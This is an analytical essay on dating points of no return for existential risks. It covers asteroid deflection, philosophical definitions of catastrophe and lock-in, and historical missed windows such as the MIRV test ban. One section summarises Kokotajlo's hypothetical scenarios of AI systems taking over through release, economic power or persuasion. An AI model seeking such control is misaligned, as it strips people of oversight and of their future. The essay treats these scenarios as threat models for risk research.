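# Finding Points of No Return for Existential Risk Before They Pass

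## What a point of no return is

A point of no return is the moment after which a particular group of people, with the means they have, can no longer do much to prevent a specific bad outcome. Researchers who study existential risk, the risk that humanity loses most of what its future could hold, use the term for the last moment when people can still avoid such a loss. That moment can come years before anything visibly goes wrong.

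### One asteroid, three dates

In April 2021, space agencies at the Planetary Defense Conference rehearsed their response to an asteroid impact. In the fictional scenario, astronomers find an object on 19 April and calculate that it may hit the Earth on 20 October.

Deflecting an asteroid means changing its speed slightly and then waiting. A change of one centimetre per second displaces it by about 80 kilometres in three months and by more than 3,000 in ten years, before one counts the way an orbit magnifies the shift. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. With decades of warning, a change of a few millimetres per second may be enough, according to The Indian Express' *If an asteroid heads for Earth, can we stop it?*

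The rehearsal allowed six months between the asteroid's discovery and its impact. Barbee, Benson and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* that deflecting the asteroid would take a push of 25.5 centimetres per second six months before impact, 39.6 at four months and 65.9 at three. No spacecraft could reach it earlier than about three months before impact, so the push would have to be about 65.9 centimetres per second. If the asteroid were about 130 metres across, ramming it that hard would take about 294,000 kilograms of spacecraft, or 37 launches of a very large rocket, starting two weeks after the discovery. The push would also almost certainly break the asteroid up, and might leave large pieces on course for the Earth.

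So when astronomers found the object, it was already too late to deflect it. Chodas and Wheeler (2021) concluded in *Asteroid 2021 PDC Detected by Radar* that a more sensitive sky survey would almost certainly have detected the asteroid in 2014, and that seven years' warning would have made a simple ramming mission feasible. The last chance to deflect it therefore passed unnoticed sometime between 2014 and early 2021.

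The loss date is when the outcome becomes practically unavoidable. The event date is when the outcome happens, which in the simulated strike is 20 October 2021. The discovery date is when people learn that the outcome had become unavoidable, which in the simulation is later than the night an astronomer first saw the object. In ESA's *Lessons learnt from simulated strike* (2021), the advisory group on space missions concluded on 30 June that nothing could launch in time. In other cases, the discovery date may fall after the event, when historians go through the papers, or it may never come.

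The loss date depends on what people are able to do. Barbee and colleagues also designed hypothetical missions to blow the asteroid apart with a nuclear device, using a rocket that could leave within weeks, though no such rocket exists. The designs with the heaviest payloads leave Earth between 10 and 15 June, and the device would have disposed of the asteroid in about 64% of the cases they modelled. If that rocket were ready, the loss date would move to the middle of June or a little later, and people would still have a decision to make after the astronomers' warning in April. The loss date could also arguably be earlier, because nobody can deflect an asteroid that nobody has seen, and a telescope that was to see this one in 2014 needed money well before then.

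Better observation can show sooner whether an asteroid will hit, as it did with 2024 YR4. Early estimates of its orbit allowed for an impact on the Earth in December 2032. Astronomers ruled that out, but a collision with the Moon was still possible when the asteroid became too faint for ground telescopes, which could not observe it again until 2028. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the James Webb Space Telescope found it in February 2026, and shows that it will pass some 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. Ground telescopes could not have settled the question until two years later. If an asteroid were on course for the Earth, finding out two years earlier would leave nearly seven years to prepare a mission instead of four or five.

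Most objects of the relevant size get no such attention. Verkkouutiset's *Hälyttävä havainto* reports an estimate by Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, that there are about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres, of which NASA can locate some 40%. Nancy Chabot, who led the 2022 mission that shifted an asteroid's orbit by ramming it, said that no similar spacecraft is ready now. If one of the roughly 15,000 asteroids that NASA can't locate is on course to hit Earth, its loss date could be passing now.

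### What there is to lose

The asteroid in the rehearsal would have wrecked a region of central Europe, whereas an existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of the value humanity's future could have had. Extinction is the clearest example. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *The Precipice* (2020), described two others in an interview with Andy Fitch, both of which leave people alive, perhaps for a very long time. In one, civilisation collapses and the environment is so badly damaged that the survivors can never rebuild and their descendants remain foragers. In the other, which Ord calls "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes over the whole globe and nobody ever escapes it.

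A death toll is a poor guide to losses of this kind. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps a tenth of the world's, yet civilisation did not collapse, as Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book. Humanity could still go on to do nearly everything that had been possible before the plague. But a seizure of power that no later generation could undo might kill nobody and still close off most of the good futures.

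How bad that would be depends on how much future there is. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years, that *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000, and that the Earth should stay habitable for complex life for at least another 500 million. Ord also holds that future people count as much as people now alive. If both points are right, almost everything at stake lies in the future, so an event that spares the living but ruins the future is in the same class as one that kills everyone now alive. This conclusion depends mostly on the second point. A reader who gives little weight to people not yet born will judge a permanent tyranny mainly by its effect on people now alive, and may well think mass death far worse.

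Human extinction may also be less final than it looks. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. If such successors would do about as well as humans, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears. These are guesses that nobody has a way to check, but they narrow the gap in value between extinction and a bad future that people survive, which is a reason to look for loss dates for both.

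People usually learn where a limit is by crossing it a few times. But an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, as Ord told Fitch, so people have to estimate its loss date beforehand from indirect evidence.

### The time of action

In this field the idea goes back to a remark Ord made in March 2020. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked how seriously to take his book's estimate of a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. Ord explained that the figure includes some scenarios in which the catastrophe has not yet happened. Climate change acts with long delays, so by 2100 humanity might already be past the point at which anyone could stop a later collapse. Ord said that "the time when you can do something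 about it" matters more than the date of the event.

Ord then used an asteroid as the clear example. The critical time is the last moment when people could launch a deflection programme, or start to stockpile food and still have enough. For the largest asteroids, the loss date may simply be the last day to start stockpiling food. Ord had learned while writing the book that no known deflection method works on an object big enough to threaten extinction, because an asteroid ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one that is one kilometre across.

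By Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens at this moment, when humanity loses its potential, though the deaths may follow much later. This usage is slightly odd because it allows for a catastrophe that nobody notices. Using separate names for the loss date and the event date avoids the oddity. A forecast of the probability of existential catastrophe "this century", in Ord's sense, therefore includes every case in which the loss falls before 2100, even if the event comes centuries later.

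### Kokotajlo's essay

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, applied the same thought to artificial intelligence in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) and quoted Ord's remark in support. He started from career advice. People choosing a career often want to know how soon very capable AI will arrive, because long training makes little sense if AI takes over before they can use what they learned. Kokotajlo replied that they should ask about an earlier date.

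Suppose that a doctorate and the research after it would produce useful results in ten years, that AI systems would gain political control of the world in twenty, and that the last good chance to prevent this passes in seven. The results would arrive ten years before the takeover, but they would be worthless for preventing it because they would come three years too late. In practice nobody knows when the last good chance will pass, so the plan loses value in proportion to the probability that this happens before the work is ready.

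Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". This definition refers to a specific, fairly small group. Elsewhere, the essay describes the point of no return as having significantly less influence over the future than before, which is a different test. Making the definition exact is a separate task. The essay's argument relies on three examples.

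In the first case, a company has built an AI system that acts on its own and surpasses humans, and keeps it "in its box", cut off from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it, or make its goals match those of its builders. Other developers will soon build their own versions and release them, because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only the first company's system would be strong enough to oppose the released ones, and it is just as unsafe. The AI conquest might take years, but Kokotajlo considers the outcome settled while the first system is still in the box. This conclusion depends on several conditions holding at once. If the rivals were further behind, or if governments could stop them by force or treaty, the situation would still be an emergency, but there would be options left.

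In the second example, many AIs have spread through the economy. None is superhuman, and each is good at a narrow range of tasks, but their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. People then wish that they had done the safety research earlier, or built a political movement when it would have met less resistance. A slowdown is still physically possible, and the political opposition to it sometimes weakens, for instance after an accident, so this kind of loss date is much harder to determine than an asteroid's.

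In the remaining example, AI is still unimpressive at most things but very good at persuasion, and the factions with the most money and data have the best tools. These tools make public argument so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people worried about AI risk has itself broken up or become worse at finding the truth. This case is the least likely to have a discovery date, because people would need sound collective judgement to notice that they had lost it.

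All three are stories, and Kokotajlo offers them only to show that control can be lost before the visible takeover. The follow-up essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, gives more of an argument. Many forecasters had treated a sharp rise in world economic growth as the sign that transformative AI had arrived. Kokotajlo answers that AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but that nobody has shown that the two depend on the same capabilities or follow them after the same delay. Speeding up the whole economy requires new factories and AI cheap enough to replace a great many workers, while steering a political faction might require only one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day. Kokotajlo claims only that the point of no return could well come first, and allows that it could also come years after growth takes off.

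The follow-up cites European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Non-Europeans would have found it much harder to change the outcome in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500. Kokotajlo rightly warns against relying on the analogy, because one favourable case shows that control can be lost before growth accelerates, but not how often that happens. Most of those territories have also since regained their independence, so the loss, though terrible, did not last in the form it had in 1700.

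Kokotajlo says in the first essay that influence might drain away over several years rather than in a day, and that this may have already begun. In the follow-up, he says that a loss over an extended period is more likely than a sudden one. Some critics doubt that a point of no return exists at all.

### How long a loss lasts

Path dependence is the lasting influence of an event that could easily have gone otherwise. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is created. Even if the winner's way of governing changed beyond recognition over the centuries, the future could still be better or worse because of which country won.

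Lock-in is a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. Forethought's essay takes this definition from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. MacAskill rejects defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because that would exclude a central case, in which rulers could change their society at any time but predictably never will. Under the adopted definition, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. In 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls human extinction a really good example of a locked-in change because recovery from it is so unlikely.

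History could still settle into a lasting state, even though it has mostly been in flux so far, which is a reason to doubt that anything people do now will last. MacAskill compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. This is a personal judgement, but if it is roughly right, a search limited to those two outcomes would miss most of the important points of no return.

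Lock-in and a point of no return often coincide, but they are different. A society could lock in something good, such as a lasting end to slavery, which would not be a loss. A group can also pass its point of no return while the outcome is still open. For example, Kokotajlo's risk reducers might lose all their influence while the outcome still depends on whether the AI's goals happen to be tolerable, or on what some government does for its own reasons.

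To find points of no return in advance, researchers first have to specify the loss. They then collect candidate moments from windows that people missed in the past and from imagined failures traced backward. Next, they test which of these steps people could reverse and, where a model allows it, compute the boundary beyond which no action helps. That boundary gives them the latest date for starting to act. They then watch for its approach and choose when to act.

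## How to specify the loss: whose options, which means, how much

Answering the question "when will it be too late?" requires first specifying the outcome, the group that would have to prevent it, the actions that group could really take (its intervention set), and the loss threshold. The loss threshold, α (alpha), is the fraction of the future's expected value that must be lost to count as losing most of it.

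Zack M. Davis, a writer who criticised Kokotajlo's essay, used the example of a falling one-kilogram ball to explain why the means matter. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to catch the ball without knowing what is available to catch it with. Suppose a net breaks if the ball's momentum (its mass times its speed) is above some limit. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so its momentum rises by 9.8 units every second. A net that holds up to 19.6 units can therefore catch the ball during the first two seconds, and one that holds 29.4 can catch it during the first three. If the ball started 100 metres up, it lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of about 44 units. A net that holds 45 units can catch it at any time during the fall, so there is no point of no return before the impact.

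Davis concluded that it makes no sense to work out the deadline first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy, because the deadline depends on the net's strength. A buyer can instead use a schedule of the strength needed at each moment. The engineers in the asteroid rehearsal drew up such a schedule for the push their spacecraft would need.

Changing the group or the outcome also changes the deadline. If the net is in a locked shed, only people with a key have it in their intervention set. If the only goal is to keep the ball from landing on a child, a bystander can still move the child after it is too late to use any net.

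The word "really" in the definition of the intervention set rules out a trivial answer. Another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay noted that, in an extreme sense of "could", it is never too late to prevent an AI catastrophe, because somebody could always type out the code of a safe superintelligence. But nobody knows what to type, so nobody can choose to do this. An intervention set should include only actions that a group knows how to attempt, each with its chance of success.

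### Which outcome

Calling an outcome irreversible does not specify it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein thinks environmentalists who warn of irreversible harm mean one of two more definite things. They may mean that it is worth paying now to keep a choice open until more is known, as an investor might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today. Economists call this option value. Or they may mean the loss of something different in kind from whatever might replace it, such as a species.

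Kai Spiekermann's *Irreversible Loss* (2022) also defends the notion against the charge that it is empty, and gives three reasons to avoid some irreversible losses: they close off options in an uncertain future, people care about some goods beyond their own lifetimes, and the living may have duties to later generations. Points of no return mainly concern the first reason, the loss of options. If losses differ in kind, setting a loss threshold is still a problem, because α is a fraction of a total, and a total requires putting everything that matters on one scale.

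Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that even human extinction, which seems the easiest outcome to state, takes some care to specify. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be premature extinction. It would be no disaster if our descendants evolved into another intelligent species, or left the Earth and lived well elsewhere. Greaves therefore arrives at the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This definition still leaves out the permanent tyranny and the unrecovered collapse that Ord described.

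To include them, she uses extinction as a yardstick. An existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, and the value of humanity's future is what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This yardstick works only for people who think extinction would be very bad. Some people may disagree because they give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or because they think the harm humans do to other animals outweighs the value of all human lives. They could still consider a world dictatorship a catastrophe, but they would need a different yardstick to measure it.

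### Why learning of a loss is not the loss

In the simplest definition Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger was then arguably an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd, since nobody could have known and it would not have been rational to spend anything on preventing it. But the definition is useless for finding loss dates, because the search would end at an ordinary act like this one, and people looking ahead could never identify the next.

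So Greaves turns to expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. An event is then a catastrophe if it greatly lowers this sum. Choosing which probabilities to use is difficult, as Greaves shows with a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner core knows that it has AI technology that makes its rule permanent.

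Suppose the public finds out twenty years later. Expected value calculated from the public's evidence falls somewhat at the takeover and collapses on the day of the discovery, so the discovery looks like the catastrophe. If the public never finds out, the collapse never comes. Both results are wrong, because the future was already lost when the regime took over.

Greaves offers two ways to avoid this. One is to keep the same evidence but consider what an event would cause, rather than what people should believe after learning that it happened. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging. News that the dictatorship is permanent is strong evidence of a bleak future but does not cause one, so imaging on the news leaves the probability of lock-in unchanged. The takeover does cause a bleak future, so it counts as a catastrophe.

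The other way is to replace evidence with objective chances, which can change without anyone noticing. Greaves's Candidate Definition 4.4 says that an existential catastrophe occurs between a time t₁ and a later time t₂ if

E[V, p₁] − E[V, p₂] > α × (E[V, p₁] − E[V, p₁ˣ])

Here V is the value of a complete possible history of the world, and p₁ and p₂ give the chance of each possible history at t₁ and t₂. E[V, p₁] and E[V, p₂] are the expected values of the future at those times. X is humanity's immediate and painless extinction, and p₁ˣ is what the chances at t₁ become if we suppose, by imaging, that X happens. The left side is the fall in expected value, and the bracket on the right is the amount there was to lose. α is a number below 1. In Secret Lock-in, the chances change at the takeover, not at the discovery.

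Greaves means chance in the everyday sense, as when we say a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, or when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. These can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens had a probability of 1 all along, and the expected value of the future never changes. But the many theories above the level of physics, from chemistry to psychology to the social sciences, may give different chances for the same event. For this reason, Greaves leans towards evidence and imaging, while allowing that others could reasonably prefer chances.

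For dating a loss, chances seem the better choice. The evidential version has trouble with losses that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and people have known it since, their evidence in 2023 already includes it, so relative to that evidence it does not lower expected value or count as a catastrophe. It could still count as one relative to the evidence of 2010, but then every claim would need a date for its evidence as well as its loss. With chances, the loss happens once, at the takeover. Researchers can only estimate the chances from their evidence, so their estimates of the loss date will change as they learn more.

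### How much counts as most

Suppose that the expected value of the future is 0.6 on some scale, that an event lowers it to 0.2, and that extinction would make it 0. The event removes 0.4 of the original 0.6, or 67%. This is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. Greaves considers either figure reasonable and thinks the vagueness is appropriate, because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague too. Two researchers who agree about every fact can therefore disagree about whether it is too late, because they use different values of α.

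The value after extinction matters as much as α. If other species or aliens might rebuild something worthwhile, that value is above zero. If it is 0.15, extinction loses only 0.45, and the same fall from 0.6 to 0.2 is 89% as bad as extinction. MacAskill guesses that such successors might make preventing extinction worth 75% less, which would put the value after extinction at 0.45. The fall to 0.2 would then be well over twice as bad as extinction, and even a fall from 0.6 to 0.46 would pass a 90% threshold. These percentages mean little unless whoever uses them states what they think would follow extinction.

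Losses can also add up without any single event standing out. If ten events in a row each destroy 10% of what remains, the total loss is about 65%. None of the ten comes near a threshold of 50% alone, but their combined loss passes it at the seventh, when 48% is left. Under Candidate Definition 4.4, whether this is a catastrophe depends on the interval. There is no catastrophe if t₁ is just before the fourth event and t₂ is just after it, but there is one if t₁ is before the first event and t₂ is after the last. In the second case, the definition does not specify the day on which the catastrophe happened.

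Suppose the ten losses occur one per year, on 1 January from 2031 to 2040, and that people could undo each loss for three years afterwards but almost certainly won't. "The earliest point of no return" could then refer to three different dates.

| Reading of "earliest" | Date | Value lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single drop | 1 January 2031 | 10% |
| The last date at which full recovery is possible | end of 2033 | 27% |
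| The first date at which the total loss passes one half | 1 January 2037 | 52% |

The largest drop comes first because 10% of the whole is more than 10% of what is left later. A historian looking for what went wrong might care about it most, but it is a poor deadline, since people can still recover everything for another three years. The end of 2033 is more useful for somebody deciding when to act, because after it some of the loss is permanent, though at that stage only a tenth of the original value. If α is 50%, an existential catastrophe has happened by 2037. Unless forecasters say which of these dates they mean, two who agree on the facts could appear to disagree by six years.

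Greaves's preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. Otherwise a short episode could qualify by its size alone. Her example is a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century to live in torment, and then dies, and life returns to normal. That would be a horror on the scale of extinction, but later generations would still have all their options.

### What people will do and what they could do

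In the example of the ten losses, more than half of the expected value is gone by the start of 2037, but people could still undo the latest three losses and keep about 66% of the original value. They can keep at least half until 2040, when the seventh loss becomes permanent. Expected value falls below half before this point of no return because it takes account of how likely people are to undo the losses, not only whether they could.

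Many definitions of existential catastrophe seem to be about the second, because they refer to humanity's potential. Ord's is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's is similar. Greaves distinguishes three things that "potential" might mean. It might be the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, and a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave this kind of potential intact, even though it is very probably the end of nearly everything good. Potential might also be expected value, which is the meaning Greaves recommends. Or it might be expected value on the assumption that humanity follows the best possible course of action. She rejects this because humanity is not expected to follow that course in many of the catastrophes that worry people, including permanent dictatorships,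 which would not exist if everyone acted for the best.

Her objection is convincing when the group is humanity as a whole, because that includes the dictators, who could always resign. It is much weaker when the claim names a smaller group, such as the resistance, whose best plan can include the dictators' resignation only if the resistance has some way to bring it about. So although the third meaning is a poor definition of existential catastrophe, it is close to what a definition of a point of no return needs, which is the expected value of the future if a particular group makes the best use of its own intervention set.

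The two measures can give very different dates. Suppose that the parliament of a powerful country has until the end of 2035 to pass a law that would prevent a permanent world dictatorship. The future has an expected value of 0.6 with the law and 0.2 without it. Everyone expects the law to pass until an election in 2034 brings in a majority that dislikes it. Its chance of passing then falls to 10%, and the expected value of the future falls by 60%, from 0.6 to 0.24 (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2). That is an existential catastrophe at α = 50%, but parliament can still restore the full 0.6 by passing the law. When the deadline passes without a vote, expected value falls only from 0.24 to 0.2, while the best value that parliament could achieve falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

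If a campaign group outside parliament can raise the chance of the law from 10% to 15%, its best efforts are worth 0.02 after the election. The group may have lost most of its influence on election night, even though parliament keeps all of its influence for another year.

If the people in the other dictatorship overthrow it despite having only a 1% chance, Greaves would describe this as an existential catastrophe followed by an equally large piece of good fortune. Similarly, a claim that a group has passed its point of no return can be correct even if things later turn out well, because the claim is about how much the group could do to improve the odds.

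Lock-in raises some of the same issues. The full definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which Forethought's essay quotes, requires "notable" uncertainty about a feature of society before the lock-in and "significantly" less after it. The feature can keep changing, so a society could be locked into an endless cycle of boom and bust. They also define a special case, global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

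"Notable" and "significantly" have no numbers attached, so a claim about lock-in needs a threshold, just as a claim about catastrophe does. The threshold for lock-in applies to a fall in the spread of possible outcomes, whereas Greaves's formula measures a fall in their average. If the future has an even chance of being worth 0.3 or 0.9 and an event settles it at 0.6, the event locks in a great deal without changing the expected value. The people who were working towards 0.9 have still lost their chance of reaching it, and a claim about their point of no return would capture that loss.

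### Whether influence runs out on a particular date

Davis had a deeper objection than the one about the net. Influence over the future depends on so many causes that Davis expected no usefully identifiable point of no return to exist. If one did exist, that would be surprising and need an explanation. AI systems seizing control would be a physical event with a definite date, but the date on which it became too late depends on which alternatives one considers.

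Davis argued that someone like Kokotajlo, who expects powerful AI soon and doubts that anyone will align it, should think most of the loss is already in the past. Davis placed some of the loss at OpenAI's founding and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the alignment problem. Davis placed some in the nineteenth century, because Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer, was not the same person as Samuel Butler, who wrote about the evolution of machines, and some in ancient Greece, where no one discovered natural selection. Another commenter proposed 1837 as the point of no return if AI can't be aligned, since Babbage might have kept his idea to himself.

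Kokotajlo replied that he had meant to measure the loss against the influence people have now. Even if they had far more five years ago, the point of no return comes when they lose most of the little they still have. He also noted that his definition had always referred to a particular "we", and he thought most readers already understood that the date depended on the group's situation.

His reply deals with Babbage and the Greeks. Nobody alive can act in 1837, so the options people had then are in nobody's intervention set, and a plan made today can ignore them without loss. But the present keeps moving. If a group loses 10% of its remaining influence every year and always measures from the present, it will always be about seven years from losing half its influence. It could correctly repeat this forecast every year until it had no influence left. To avoid this, the claim needs a fixed baseline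 date.

Davis is right that no such date exists independently of the choices that go into it, and "the day" in Kokotajlo's definition does suggest an event that people could point to. The date can still be useful. A radioactive sample decays smoothly, and nothing special happens to it at its half-life, but the half-life is exact and people plan by it. In a smooth decline, however, the date moves when the threshold changes, and trying several thresholds will show this. In the example of the ten losses, total loss passes 25% in 2033, 50% in 2037 and 60% in 2039, so a single date would be misleading and a forecaster should give the range. In the example of the law, the best that parliament can achieve falls by 67% at one deadline, so every threshold below 67% gives the same day. Some real cases have a sudden drop like this, such as when a launch window closes or a treaty expires. Whether the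 loss of control over AI would have one is an open question.

Influence can also grow. One participant in the discussion observed that people today are trying to shape outcomes they can't see, and that in later years they may know enough to help. Political will comes and goes, so a government that won't act this year may act after an accident. A group may therefore have too little influence long before its point of no return, which is the last day on which it has enough.

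"Enough" needs a number too, because a campaign group and a parliament can't be expected to make the same difference. With that and the baseline date added to the original four items, a well-specified claim has this form:

> *This date* is the last on which *this group* could, by *these actions*, lower the chance of *this outcome* by at least *this much*. The outcome is a loss of more than *this fraction* of the future's expected value as it stood on *this baseline date*.

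## Dating missed windows in history

Past cases are good practice for making claims of this form, because historians know how things turned out and can often read what the people involved wrote at the time. A missed window is a past period when an available action would probably have prevented a loss, but nobody took it. Humanity did not lose most of its future in any of the four cases below, so they can test the dating method but little else about existential losses.

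To date a window, a historian names the action, checks whether the people concerned could have taken it, estimates what it would have changed, and looks for the last date on which it would still have worked. The estimate is usually the weakest part. It is a counterfactual, a claim about a history that never happened. The cases include one in which governments acted in time, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, because a sample of only failures could not show which features of a case are associated with failure.

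### A ban on testing multiple warheads, 1969–70

Early intercontinental missiles carried one nuclear warhead each. In the 1960s, American engineers developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let a single missile send several warheads to targets far apart. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos. With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each silo it destroys. With three, it can aim two warheads at every enemy silo and still have about 330 missiles left, so each side has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

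Opponents of MIRVs proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop flight-testing them. Satellites and radar could observe a test from abroad, but they could not show how many warheads were on a missile in its silo. Only on-site inspectors could count those, and the Soviet government would not admit inspectors. A ban would therefore be fairly easy to check until one side had tested enough to trust the weapon. After that, the other side would have to assume its rival was deploying MIRVs, and respond.

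In *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1969), a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives called this moment the "point of no return". After hearing 15 witnesses, the subcommittee found no firm evidence that either country had reached it. The Pentagon planned to finish testing its two MIRVed missiles in June 1970. Its head of research, John Foster, knew of nobody in the intelligence agencies who thought the Soviets had finished testing theirs. The subcommittee concluded in October 1969 that some time remained, "albeit a very limited period".

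American officials had seen the problem well before then. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, used American archives to reconstruct their response. State Department staff proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons in January 1967. The first MIRV test took place on 16 August 1968, and the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days later ended plans for arms talks that autumn. In April 1969, Senator Edward Brooke urged President Nixon to propose a moratorium on tests. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, advised against it because it would limit Nixon's options. By June, the Air Force had flown seven tests of its MIRVed Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more for the following year.

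That same month, Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no new launchers, missile defences or MIRVs. His agency had worked out that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads at American silos. Nixon forbade Smith to put the plan to the Soviets. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. The United States began to deploy MIRVs in June 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974.

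If the outcome is that both countries have MIRVs and the action is a test ban without inspectors, the loss date is between the summer of 1969 and June 1970. The event date is 1974. The discovery date depends on the person. Anyone who accepted the subcommittee's reasoning could have known by the summer of 1970 that the window had closed, but Kissinger expressed regret only at the end of 1974.

The time needed to negotiate a ban makes the window narrower. The first SALT agreement took thirty months to negotiate. At that pace, talks on a MIRV ban would have had to start in December 1967, before anyone had flown a MIRV, for the ban to be ready by June 1970. A simple moratorium could have taken effect much sooner, which helps explain why 113 members of the House put their names to resolutions asking for one.

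There is fairly good evidence that the United States could have monitored a test ban. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), a panel of senior outside advisers told the Nixon administration that it could do so without inspectors. Some witnesses told the subcommittee that the Soviets might cheat, for instance by releasing only one warhead in a test or by hiding the tests in clouds of radar-reflecting chaff, and its members wanted extra rules on missile launches to prevent this.

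The political part is much weaker. American negotiators wanted to limit testing and deployment, while the Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment and refused inspections, according to the American *Special SALT Brief* (1972). *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973) records that the Soviet delegate Vladimir Semenov was already arguing for a production ban in April 1970. Such a ban would have let the Soviets catch up in testing, and nobody could have verified compliance from space. Kieninger says Kissinger could block Smith's plan by insisting on inspections that he knew the Soviets would refuse. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of the first SALT agreement. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have overcome Pentagon opposition to a ban and then persuaded the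 Soviets to accept it.

The closing date is therefore better established than whether the window was ever open. A test ban of this kind could hardly have worked after the middle of 1970, but nobody knows whether the Soviets would have agreed to one in 1969, because Nixon never let Smith ask. The date also depends on which interventions are considered. The Soviet government accepted on-site inspections in the late 1980s, and in January 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed a treaty to remove MIRVs from land-based missiles. That treaty never came into force, but by then the lack of inspectors was no longer the obstacle.

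### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

*MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) recounts that Kissinger told reporters on 3 December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Michael Krepon, who wrote the retrospective, rejects the implication that the danger was hard to see at the time. In his view, Kissinger and every other important participant knew that MIRVs would mean many more warheads, vulnerable silos and a faster arms race, and they preferred this to giving up the weapon. The arms control agency's calculation from June 1969 supports Krepon, since it had reached Kissinger's staff.

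Kissinger remembered the past as more obscure than it was. Most people make the opposite mistake. Once they know how something turned out, they think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff first measured the effect in a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read an ending, a different one for each group, which the experimenters presented as true: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All the students then judged how likely each of the four endings had been, given the account.

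Those who had read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False endings had a similar effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that result 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had read no ending. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, the ending seemed more likely to the people who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

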